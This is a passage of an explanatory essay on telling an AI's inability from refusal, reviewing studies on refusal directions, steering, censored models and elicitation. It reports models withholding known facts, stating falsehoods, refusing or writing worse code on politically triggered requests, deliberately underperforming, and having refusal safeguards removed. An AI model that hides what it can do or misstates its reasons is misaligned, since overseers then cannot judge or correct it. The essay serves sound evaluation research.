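A model's behavior may reveal more about its limits than its predictions do. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four Qwen3 models could answer science questions directly or search for outside help. They searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong. Yet *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that models almost never gave up on arithmetic puzzles beyond their ability, even when told they could. Perhaps models respond to difficulty more readily when they can look for help than when they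 have to give up.

A model may also decline a task it expects to complete. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models could solve about half the tasks. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, although its average predicted chance of success remained well above 50%. Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference to risk aversion. An overseer who read each declined contract as a report of inability would have rated the model's skill lower than the model itself did.

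Training can improve these judgments. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, rewarded models for correctly choosing between solving a problem and handing it to a stronger system. On math problems, one small model's score for these choices rose from 0.51 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. To determine the correct choices, the researchers had each model try every problem five times. One correct answer was enough in math, but multiple-choice science questions required three because they are easier to guess. Whether a model counts as able to solve a problem therefore depends partly on how many correct answers the evaluator requires.

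### Comparing matched requests

A matched pair consists of two requests that need the same skill but differ in sensitivity. If the system carries out the harmless one and says "I can't" to the other, it probably has the skill, and the obstacle is a rule or a decision. If it does neither, it may lack the skill, or it may be refusing both. Anthropic's ASCII-art prompts were such pairs.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a larger comparison. The security company gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 the same 50 programming tasks many times, changing only the description of the client. When the client was run by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, the model refused 45% of the time. Western models almost always wrote the code.

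DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so CrowdStrike could see what came before each refusal. The model typically wrote a detailed plan, often with pieces of code, and then replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, so the refusal must have come from the model itself. The plans are unusually good evidence against inability, because the model had done part of the work before refusing.

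A sensitive subject can also lower the quality of the work, which is harder to recognize. In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code in 19% of cases when the prompt didn't describe the client, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Anyone who saw only the second figure would think the model was a slightly worse programmer. But Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked an especially bad result. CrowdStrike tested 121 descriptions, and some were bound to score badly by chance, although the company says that several differences were statistically significant.

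Matched requests can also cover missing knowledge. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something made up or otherwise unknowable, and another asks about something real but sensitive. Each of these two prompts has a nearly identical partner that a model should answer. For example, all four might ask how to find a phone number, but for different people or organizations. The researchers call declining the first prompt *knowledge-based refusal* and declining the second *safety-based refusal*.

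The researchers kept only sets in which six models refused both problem prompts and answered both partner prompts. This makes the contrast clear but doesn't establish why the models refused. A model might decline to find a fictional person's phone number because phone numbers are private, without noticing that the person doesn't exist. And because the researchers discarded sets that didn't fit this pattern, the remaining ones can't show how often models confuse the two reasons.

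Comparisons within a single conversation are much weaker. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) analyzes one 86-turn dialogue with one model. The model assessed various companies, but when asked about its own provider, it said the function wasn't available or that it couldn't judge without internal documents. Lee calls this pattern "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness, in which animals or people stop trying after repeated experiences they can't control.

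The comparison raises a fair doubt about the model's excuse, since it presumably had no internal documents from the other companies either, yet it assessed them. But the replies aren't independent. Each refusal stays in the text that the model reads before its next reply, so one early refusal could lead to many others. Lee sorts the replies into normal performance, refusal and talk about the model's own role, and defines refusal in a way that already assumes the task was feasible.

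Lee also offers a formula in which refusal becomes more likely as "alignment pressure" exceeds "competence", but never measures either quantity inside the model. Lee rightly makes no claim about what causes the pattern or how common it is, and leaves replication to later work. Researchers could test the hypothesis by asking matched questions in fresh conversations. For now, the paper offers weak evidence about the model in the dialogue and hardly any about other models.

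### Changing one condition at a time

Matched requests can show that a request's subject affects the response, but they don't identify the obstacle behind a particular "I can't". To identify it, the overseer can keep the request the same and change the circumstances.

Suppose the manager says, "Send the payroll file to the accountant", and the agent replies, "I can't do that." The IT department builds a practice copy of the office with invented salaries and a dummy email address, so that sending the file does no harm. It then repeats the request in fresh sessions after making one or more of these changes:

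- **Permission:** The finance director waives the policy in writing.
- **Tool:** The agent gets a working mail tool.
- **Information:** The manager says which month's file to send.

Each change can be present or absent, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations, including the original situation. If *O* is the set of obstacles and *C* is the set of changes that remove them, then in the simplest case:

the agent sends the right file ⇔ *O* ⊆ *C*

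The agent sends the file when the changes remove every obstacle, so the smallest set of changes that works shows what the obstacles were.

| What it takes for the agent to send the right file | What this supports |
|---|---|
| Permission alone | Normative "can't" |
| The tool alone | Physical "can't" |
| The month alone | Epistemic "can't" |
| Permission and the tool, but neither alone | Normative and physical |
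| Permission and the month, but neither alone | Normative and epistemic |
| The tool and the month, but neither alone | Physical and epistemic |
| All three changes, and nothing less | All three senses |
| Nothing; it sends the file when asked again | No fixed obstacle; the first reply may have been a false denial |
| Any one of the three changes | The agent may be responding to encouragement |
| No combination works | A lack of skill, an unknown obstacle or a decision not to send it |

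The rows with two obstacles show how changing one condition at a time can mislead. Suppose the agent has no mail tool and the policy forbids sending the file. The manager obtains a waiver, but the agent still doesn't send the file, so the manager concludes that the policy didn't matter. In another session, IT installs the tool but there is no waiver. The agent still doesn't send the file, so the tool seems irrelevant too. Both conclusions are wrong, because either obstacle alone was enough to stop the agent.

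Starting with all three changes and withdrawing them one at a time is often quicker. If the agent sends the file with all the changes in place but stops when the waiver is withdrawn, the policy is an obstacle. This takes four combinations instead of eight, and with ten possible obstacles it would take 11 instead of 1,024. But it only works if the agent sends the file with all the changes in place.

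If it still doesn't, the earlier tests can narrow down the causes. Someone can type the tool calls by hand, as in McCarthy's test. If the file arrives, the tools and access are fine. The manager can then ask the agent to email the lunch menu to the same address. If the agent does, it knows how to send a file, so the remaining causes are a rule it hasn't mentioned or a decision not to send this particular file. Explaining that the accountant has a deadline might change a decision, but it might also change how the agent interprets a rule.

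Real changes are rarely as clean as those in the table. "You may send the April file" grants permission and also identifies the month. A new mail tool may suggest that the company wants the agent to send mail. The agent might reasonably suspect that the waiver is forged, in which case the policy still applies. IT should therefore include a session with an irrelevant change, such as a notice that the canteen has moved, and repeat every combination several times. It should also record how the file was sent, since an agent without a mail tool may find another way to send it.

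RefusalBench works in the opposite direction. Muhamed and colleagues started with questions that leading models answered correctly and added one flaw at a time, so that they could attribute a new refusal to the flaw. They also included slight flaws that a competent model should be able to resolve. Without these controls, GPT-4o would have looked very good at spotting bad information, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

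### Training the system to try

The strongest test changes the system through fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. This is a form of *elicitation*, which means trying to bring out the best performance a system is capable of, through better prompts or more training. Fine-tuning can teach a model to attempt what it used to refuse. If the model then succeeds, it may already have had the ability, or it may have learned it from the examples. The overseer can tell which only if the examples leave out the knowledge or skill being tested.

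Chinese models provide a natural experiment because their developers train them to withhold politically sensitive facts that other sources can confirm. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. For comparison, they collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored American model and had a different model check them. The Qwen models sometimes refused to answer, but they also changed the subject, left out facts or stated falsehoods. Occasionally they answered correctly, which suggested that they had learned more than their answers usually showed.

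The researchers then fine-tuned the models on examples of honest answers about unrelated subjects. Across ten responses to each question, the smaller model's answers included 26% of the facts before fine-tuning and 73% after. The new examples contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the facts must already have been in the model. They also did not come from a Western model through the examples, since the method generally worked better when the examples were generated by the censored models.

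Training on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, so some of the improvement may come from disrupting the censorship rather than encouraging honesty. Either way, the information was already in the model when it didn't give it. Simpler methods, such as putting 16 truthful answers to other questions in the prompt, also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

Researchers can also make a version of a model that doesn't refuse. They find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing harmful requests, remove it from the model's parameters, and train the model lightly to repair any damage. If this version does what the original said it couldn't, the original probably had the skill. However, a model that no longer refuses may still lie, and Casademunt and colleagues tested such versions on questions they had chosen because they often led to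 false answers. They expected the method to work better on questions that a model always refuses.

The same study suggests that models judge their own answers better when the answers are presented as another model's. When the researchers did this with the censored models, the models identified their false answers nearly as well as an uncensored model did. But when the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. The payroll manager could likewise show the agent a record of its refusal, present it as another agent's work, and ask what the obstacle was.

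Visible reasoning is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. For 72 of them, about 11%, the reasoning used words from the topic but the final answer used none. This happened with none of the 20 neutral topics. The model evidently dropped the subject between reasoning and answering, but it could have copied those words from the question, so the count doesn't show that it knew the suppressed facts.

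### Why success and failure are not equally informative

If a system succeeds, and neither luck nor the test itself can explain it, then it has the ability. If it fails, the overseer may not have found the right method. The best result so far is therefore only a floor:

ability ≥ the best performance under any method tried

After fine-tuning, the smaller Qwen model still didn't reveal 27% of the facts. It may lack this knowledge, or it may still be withholding some of it, since Casademunt and colleagues found no method that removed every falsehood. Systems can also underperform on purpose, and those failures don't show what the systems are unable to do.

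Training can destroy the ability it is supposed to reveal. Yang and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could solve a problem, showing them only the correct label, "solve" or "delegate". On average, the models kept 34% of their original performance in math and 20% in science. An overseer who tested them only afterwards would have concluded that they had never been able to solve many of the problems. When models were instead rewarded for correct predictions, their performance barely changed.

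Under the demanding standard of Clymer and colleagues, a system must fail dangerous tasks even after developers have trained it to do them. Developers who rely on such failures should also test harmless tasks that need similar skills, before and after the training. If performance on those tasks also collapses, the training may have broken the system, and its failure on the dangerous tasks is weak evidence of what it could do before.

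## Can the senses be told apart inside the network?

Reading a network's internal activity doesn't change the model, so it can't destroy an ability the way training can. In fairly small open models, researchers can detect that a model is about to refuse, that a request looks harmful, or that a math problem has no answer. These signals are partly separate, which helps distinguish forbidden requests from unanswerable ones. They help much less when an agent has no mail tool, because hardly any of this research covers missing tools or access.

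### Directions, probes and steering

Lepori and colleagues found their directions for possible and impossible events by averaging differences in activity between two kinds of sentence. The same method gives a refusal direction when researchers compare prompts that a model refuses with prompts that it answers. A network processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can compute a separate direction at each one.

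*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions *a* and *b* agree:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. The cosine is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. For example, the cosine of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, and the cosine of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine close to 0, so even 0.4 is more similarity than chance would be likely to produce.

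A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activity, such as whether the model will refuse. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activity, but the model may not be using it.

*Steering* tests whether a direction affects what the model does. Researchers push the activity *h* along a direction *d* of length 1, or erase whatever part of *h* lies along *d*:

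steering: *h*′ = *h* + α*d*

erasing: *h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

The number α sets the strength of the push. If a push along *d* makes the model refuse and an equally strong push in a random direction doesn't, then *d* is related to refusing.

### From one refusal direction to several

In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported that 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, each had one direction that controlled refusal. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

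The study compared harmful requests with harmless ones, so the direction could reflect a judgment of harm, a decision to refuse, or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the judgment from the decision in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They measured activity at the end of the user's request and again after the formatting markers between the request and the model's reply.

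At the end of the request, the activity grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests the model later accepted resembled other harmful requests, and harmless ones it later refused resembled other harmless ones. After the markers, the activity grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction had a cosine of only about 0.1.

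Some of that difference could come from reading the activity in two places, so the steering results are better evidence. Pushing the activity along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. To find out whether the two pushes worked in the same way, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The correct answer for a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, is "No". A push along the harmfulness direction tended to change this answer to "Certainly", while a push along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first push changed the model's judgment of the request, while the second mostly just made a negative reply more likely.

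An overseer could use the harmfulness signal to spot some false refusals. Suppose a model replies "I can't" to a question about killing a frozen computer program, but the signal in its activity marks the question as harmless. The model then probably didn't refuse because it judged the question harmful, though the signal doesn't identify the actual reason.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked at a wider range of reasons. They computed directions for 11 groups of prompts, including requests that exceed a model's abilities, such as asking a text model to transcribe a recording. They call these requests "unsupported". The table compares some of the directions in Gemma 2 9B:

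| Direction for | Cosine with unsupported requests | Cosine with general safety refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with no determinate answer | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Hate speech | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Help with crime | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Unsupported requests | 1 | 0.30 |

The directions for lacking an ability and lacking information are fairly similar, and both differ more from the direction for general safety refusals. So in this model, the physical and epistemic senses of "can't" seem closer to each other than either is to the normative sense.

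Part of this pattern may come from the choice of prompts. The unsupported, incomplete, indeterminate and humanizing requests come from CoCoNot, while the general safety prompts come from WildGuard. The researchers subtracted the same harmless WildGuard prompts each time, so anything peculiar to CoCoNot's wording would end up in every direction computed from its prompts. The direction for CoCoNot's own safety prompts has a cosine of 0.69 with the unsupported direction, compared with 0.30 for the direction for WildGuard's safety prompts.

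Erasing a direction gives evidence that depends less on such comparisons. When Joad and colleagues erased a direction based on safety refusals, Gemma no longer refused any requests for help with crime, but it still refused 45% of the unsupported requests it had refused before. Refusals for lack of ability must therefore depend partly on something the safety direction doesn't capture.

Strong steering hides these differences. A strong push along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of prompts, harmful or not. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording. Some directions produced talk of harm or the law, and others produced statements that the model couldn't do such things.

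In one experiment, the researchers rewrote harmful prompts as requests on the same topics that exceed a model's abilities, and computed a new direction from them. They then steered Gemma along this direction while giving it 50 harmful prompts. Without steering, 6 replies gave a lack of ability or the model's nature as the reason for refusing, compared with 26 with steering. When asked for the procedures of human taxidermy, the unsteered model called the practice illegal, while the steered model said that an AI can't perform actions in the real world. That reason was irrelevant, since the user had only asked for an explanation.

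The method didn't always work. For instance, rewriting the prompts as requests for unsupported formats didn't lead to more replies citing inability. But the taxidermy example shows that a model's stated reason for refusing can change from a prohibition to an inability while the request and the model's skills stay the same.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing on principle

Son and colleagues made the closest comparison between missing knowledge and prohibition, using their 213 matched sets, each with two refused prompts and their answerable partners. They tested six models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and their own retrained version of each. They retrained the models because developers often don't disclose how they train models to refuse. Each retrained version learned first to decline questions it couldn't answer and then to decline harmful requests.

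They computed a direction for each kind of refusal, averaging over all the sets:

*d*ₖ = average of [*h*(knowledge-based refusal) − *h*(its partner)]

*d*ₛ = average of [*h*(safety-based refusal) − *h*(its partner)]

The cosine between *d*ₖ and *d*ₛ peaked in the early to middle layers, at between 0.70 and 0.79 depending on the model. The two kinds of refusal therefore have a lot in common inside the network.

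To split each direction into a shared part and a specific part, the researchers scaled *d*ₖ and *d*ₛ to length 1, which gives *k* and *s*. They then took the direction *c* halfway between them:

*c* = (*k* + *s*) / ‖*k* + *s*‖

shared part of *k* = (*k* · *c*)*c*

specific part of *k* = *k* − (*k* · *c*)*c*

At the peak layer, the shared parts had lengths of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific parts had lengths of 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow geometrically from the cosine, so they add no new evidence. They also make the overlap look larger than it is, since even two directions at right angles would each have a shared part of length 0.71 by this method. The cosine is a better guide to the overlap, and at 0.70 to 0.79 it is still high.

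The researchers also trained a probe to distinguish one kind of refusal from its answerable partners, then tested it on the other kind:

| Model | Peak cosine | Trained on safety, tested on knowledge | Trained on knowledge, tested on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 8B, further trained | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, further trained | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
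| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, further trained | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The last two columns give accuracy, where guessing would score 0.5. Probes trained on safety-based refusals did about as well on knowledge-based refusals as on new safety-based ones. Probes trained on knowledge-based refusals scored about 0.95 on knowledge-based refusals but hardly better than guessing on safety-based ones.

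Son and colleagues suggest that safety-based refusals depend more on the shared part. The choice of prompts could also explain the result. Many of the knowledge prompts ask about made-up people or things, while the prompts paired with them ask about real ones. A probe trained on these pairs could do well by detecting unfamiliar names, which wouldn't help it detect safety-based refusals. A probe trained on safety prompts doesn't have this shortcut, so it may have to rely on signs of refusal itself.

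The asymmetry is robust, whatever its explanation. It also appeared in two newer models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and in a separate set of 125 matched examples tested on Qwen 3.5. It did not depend on the order of the extra training, although that order had a large effect on behavior. Llama refused 75% of harmless requests that sound dangerous when it learned about harmful requests first and unanswerable questions second, but only 15% when the order was reversed.

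The probe trained to tell the two kinds of refusal apart directly is the most relevant one for an overseer, and it did poorly. Its AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was only about 0.11 higher than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. The probe for telling refusals from answers beat its own shuffled version by about 0.45. With these closely matched prompts, probes can easily detect from the network's activity that a model is about to refuse, but they are much worse at detecting why.

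### Where the grounds appear

The specific part becomes clearer toward the end of the network. Son and colleagues measured how far *d*ₖ and *d*ₛ at every layer extended along the final-layer direction specific to knowledge-based refusals. Both values stayed near zero through most of the network, then diverged in the last few layers. The researchers call this pattern "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds.

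Some of this separation comes from the method. The specific parts of *k* and *s* are exact opposites by definition, so the two measurements must have opposite signs in the final layer. Activity tends to grow from layer to layer, and the formula doesn't correct for this growth. The researchers repeated the measurement using directions from other layers and still found most of the separation late in the network, but a difference between the grounds could exist earlier along some other direction.

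The researchers interpreted the final-layer directions by checking which words each one made more likely. The shared direction favored "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". Relative to each other, the knowledge-refusal direction favored words like "presently", and the safety-refusal direction favored words like "illegal" and "privacy". Removing ten selected attention heads, components that pass information between parts of the text, weakened the knowledge-specific signal more than removing ten random ones.

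Steering along *d*ₖ or *d*ₛ made the models refuse more of the answerable prompts, though the effect was much smaller in Gemma than in Llama. In a published example, steering along only the part specific to knowledge made a refusal more about uncertainty, while steering along only the part specific to safety made it more about harm. This fits what Joad and colleagues found in the taxidermy case.

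The last layers seem more likely to prepare the explanation for a refusal than to form the grounds for it. Something in the prompt must have triggered the refusal, and the network must have processed it by the time it decided to refuse. The last layers come just before the model writes its first word, and the words they favor belong in an explanation. An overseer who reads the signal there may learn the reason the model is about to give, which could differ from what caused the refusal.

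### Recognizing an impossible task without refusing it

A model can also have a signal that a task is impossible and attempt it anyway. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied math and programming questions that have no valid answer under formal rules. Examples include the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, and a line of Python code that checks whether the number 1 starts with the character "1", which produces an error. Models often answer such questions as if they were valid, for example by giving the cotangent as 0.

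They compared questions like these with answerable ones in 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Before computing a direction, they removed the 100 main directions along which the answerable questions differed from one another. This removes much of the variation in topic and format, which could otherwise hide the difference between the two kinds of question. The resulting direction separated answerable questions from impossible ones before the model had written a word, with an average AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.907 without the removal.

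The direction doesn't seem to measure difficulty. Among questions with valid answers, the researchers scored only 0.61 at separating hard from easy, compared with 0.96 for impossibility.

The impossibility direction had an average cosine of only 0.087 with the direction for safety-based refusals, ranging from 0.02 to 0.13 across the models and the two subjects. Du and Hu conclude that the models register the impossibility, but that the signal doesn't feed into the mechanism they use to refuse harmful requests. This would help explain why Yang and Wang found that models accepted overloaded beams in engineering problems even though they could calculate the limit.

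Refusal training doesn't seem to have caused the separation. In six base models, the impossibility direction worked better, with an average AUROC of about 0.98 on the math questions. Its cosine with the safety direction was also low in these models, and assistant training changed that cosine by at most 0.11.

To test whether the impossibility direction affects behavior, the researchers steered four models by adding or subtracting it. They measured how often steering changed a model's treatment of a question, then subtracted the rate for a random direction. In Mistral 7B, adding the impossibility direction made the model treat valid questions as invalid 33 percentage points more often in math and 35 points more often in code. Subtracting it increased how often the model answered impossible questions it had previously recognized as invalid, by 38 points in math and 44 in code.

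The other three models gave more mixed results. Steering worked in both directions on code, though the effect was weaker in Qwen 3 8B. On math, it largely failed in Qwen 3 14B. Strong steering also garbled the models' output. At one of the higher strengths, about 10% of Mistral's responses to math and code questions broke down, compared with 32 to 46% for the others. Steering along the impossibility direction can clearly influence behavior, but not reliably.

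Steering hardly ever made the models use explicit refusal phrases such as "I cannot". In 47 of the 48 settings where the researchers could measure this, the rate of such phrases rose by at most 5 points. The models instead pointed out in other ways that the question was invalid, so an overseer who searches only for "I can't" would miss most of these cases.

The results concern formal impossibility, the narrowest part of the physical sense of "can". Steering had weaker effects, of 4 to 24 points, when Du and Hu used questions whose answers were missing from a given passage. They warn against treating all unanswerable questions alike. A model that detects when a cotangent is undefined may therefore be bad at detecting that it lacks information, let alone that it lacks a mail tool.

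### How a cosine of 0.75 fits with a cosine near 0

Son and colleagues found that the directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusals are closely aligned, while Du and Hu found that recognizing impossibility is almost unrelated to safety-based refusal. Both results can be true. Son and colleagues compared prompts that every model refused with prompts that every model answered, so both of their directions must include whatever happens in a network when it refuses. Du and Hu measured recognition whether or not the model acted on it, and their models almost never answered an impossible question with an explicit refusal.

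A small example makes the difference clear. Suppose a network has three directions at right angles to one another:

- *u*, for refusing, with length √3
- *k*, for missing knowledge or impossibility, with length 1
- *s*, for prohibition, with length 1

A knowledge-based refusal then shifts the activity by *u* + *k*, and a safety-based refusal shifts it by *u* + *s*. Both shifts have length 2, so their cosine is

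(*u* + *k*) · (*u* + *s*) / (2 × 2) = 3/4 = 0.75

This is in the range Son and colleagues reported. But if the model recognizes a problem and doesn't refuse, the shift in the same network is only *k*, and its cosine with *u* + *s* is 0.

Du and Hu also computed a direction from behavior, by comparing impossible questions that a model recognized as invalid with ones that it answered anyway. This direction had a cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction, but only 0.08 with safety-based refusal. The low overlap with refusal is weak evidence against a general refusal signal, because the models' replies contained little refusing. None of the 50 impossible questions checked for each model and subject got a strict refusal, and replying that a cotangent is undefined is closer to correcting the question than to refusing it.

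The two studies also measured similarity differently. When Du and Hu don't first remove the variation among answerable questions, their average cosine similarity with safety-based refusal rises from 0.087 to 0.24, and reaches 0.78 in one case. They attribute most of the increase to shared topic and format. A direct test would use the same models and questions for both comparisons, including some impossible questions that the models explicitly refuse and others that they answer.

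### A refusal that happens by default

So far, each direction has stood for something the model detects, such as harm or a missing answer. Work at Anthropic by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) suggests that some refusals don't require such detection. The researchers traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, reaches its responses. They built a substitute network from more interpretable parts, used it to form hypotheses about the original model, and tested these by suppressing or activating parts of the original.

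In this account, the model declines to answer by default. Anthropic calls this a counterintuitive finding of its study of hallucinations, which are confident but false statements. When a question mentions a familiar person or thing, parts of the network that respond to known names suppress the refusal, and the model answers. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the basketball player Michael Jordan as an example.

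Refusing by default is sensible, since a model can't have a separate signal for everything it has never heard of. But being familiar with a name is different from knowing the answer. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* notes that the signal for a known name sometimes overrides the refusal when it shouldn't. Its example is the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to turn off the refusal even if the model doesn't know the fact in question. The model may then make something up.

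An overseer looking for the cause of an epistemic "I can't" might therefore find a missing familiarity signal rather than an active signal of ignorance. This could also partly explain why knowledge-based refusals were so easy to detect in the matched prompts, since a made-up name would not be familiar. That explanation remains a guess, because the two studies used different models and methods.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. So an overseer couldn't count on it to explain a particular refusal.

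### What a signal of inability would have to show

Steering can make a direction look more important than it is. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images that didn't contain enough information to answer them. Steering along one direction changed how often the models refused, but the researchers caution that an unsteered model may not use that direction to detect that a question is unanswerable.

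They also show that the reasons models give for refusing can depend heavily on the instructions. One instruction, which did not mention evidence, told the models to refuse anything that "should not be answered" and explain why. It made refusals that cited missing evidence at least 15 percentage points more common, although the images and questions had not changed and the evidence had been missing all along.

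The network may contain no clear signal of ability. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested how well a model's activity predicts whether its answer will be correct. Features of the prompt alone, such as the category of question, predicted correctness almost as well. Adding the activity made the predictions more accurate by at most 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. The paper explains that a model has to compute its decision to refuse, so some trace of that decision must exist. But whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent correctness.

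The same argument applies to the office agent. Whether it can send the payroll file depends partly on the mail server and its account permissions. Its network can represent what it has read about these, but that information may be wrong or out of date. So even an overseer who could read the network's activity perfectly would learn only what the agent believes it can do.

This question has hardly been studied for missing tools and access. The unsupported requests studied by Joad and colleagues come closest, but they involve tasks that a kind of model can never do, such as a text model listening to a recording. A model can learn such facts about itself in training. No experiment described here includes a temporary failure, such as the payroll agent's mail tool being down this morning.

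The models are also small by the standards of 2026. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest model in these comparisons of different grounds has 70 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 15 billion. They answered single prompts, whereas an agent works through many steps and may discover an obstacle only halfway. These methods require access to a model's internal activity, which most customers of commercial systems don't have.

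None of these papers identifies an agent's option set, the actions it treats as open to it. Researchers could start by reusing the payroll tests with the mail tool, the waiver and the name of the month. They could record the agent's activity in each combination, train a probe to detect the missing tool, and test it on other tasks. The most useful cases would be those where the agent gives the wrong reason, such as citing the policy when the tool is missing and the waiver is in place. If the probe still detected the missing tool, it would be picking up more than the agent's explanation. But it would cover only the action the manager asked for, and couldn't reveal whether the agent had ever considered using the shared folder.

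## Is a trained refusal itself a kind of inability?

McCarthy's test counts the office agent as able to send the payroll file if someone could deliver the file by typing in the agent's tool calls, no matter how unlikely the agent is to make those calls itself. If training has made the agent almost certain to refuse, it seems too simple to say that it can send the file but won't. Philosophers have long argued about a similar problem in people who have the strength and skill to do something but can't bring themselves to try.

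### What would happen if the agent tried

The *conditional analysis* of ability, which the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed in 1912, separates "can't" from "won't" by asking what would happen if someone tried:

S can do A ⇔ if S tried to do A, S would do A

This handles Susie, the small child at the dartboard, better than Kratzer's formula does. It is far from clear that Susie would hit a bullseye if she tried, so it is equally unclear that she can. But as Mandelkern and colleagues point out, she can say "The world is everything that is the case". Small children don't normally say such things, but she would if she tried.

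The analysis also gives clear results for the office agent. If the agent tried to send the file, it would fail without a mail tool but succeed if only the policy were holding it back.

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapted the idea to AI. A language model may not try to do things the way a person does, so the paper uses a weaker notion of trying, in which a model "tries" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at that task. The model has the ability if, under some set of conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

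Researchers can test whether a model is trying by changing the input. Suppose a model answers "57" to the question "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the user has told the model to output 57 whatever the question, its answer will stay the same in both cases, so the model isn't adding.

An evaluator who follows this approach scores only the outputs that are attempts. A refusal isn't an attempt, so it doesn't count as a failure. Harding and Sharadin warn against judging an ability from a narrow range of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect record on the hacking runs has this problem, because it covers only the 11 runs that the model didn't refuse.

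On this account, refusal training usually leaves a model's abilities alone and makes the model try less often. Harding and Sharadin note that this training changes a model only slightly compared with all the training before it. A little further training undoes it, and users can get around it with the right prompt.

### People who can't bring themselves to try

In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined that he had a bowl of small red sugar balls in front of him but was pathologically averse to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would succeed, since his arm works. But he can't choose to, so he is "utterly unable to touch one". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the example to show that psychological obstacles can undermine an ability just as external ones can.

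Mandelkern and colleagues mention a variant about a man in a coma. If he tried to take a walk, he would take one, because he would have to be conscious to try. But he can't take a walk, since he is in a coma.

Harding and Sharadin admit that perfect refusal training would raise the same difficulty. Suppose a model never tried to produce hate speech, whatever prompt it received. They think we would want to say that training had removed the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. (They aren't sure that this conditional has a definite truth value, given how thin their notion of trying is.)

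The conditional analysis also misses some abilities people have. A good golfer who misses an easy shot was still able to make it. A healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tries to, he will concentrate on his breathing and do it abnormally.

Mandelkern and colleagues therefore put a second action into the definition:

S can do A ⇔ there is an action B, practically available to S, such that if S tried to do B, S would do A

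Someone can do A when an action B is practically available to them and doing B would result in their doing A. B may be the same as A, but it needn't be. A man can breathe normally because he could work on a paper, and he would breathe normally if he did. A golfer could have made a shot by aiming to the right of a tree. But someone with the phobia Lehrer describes can't take a sugar ball, because taking one isn't practically available to him.

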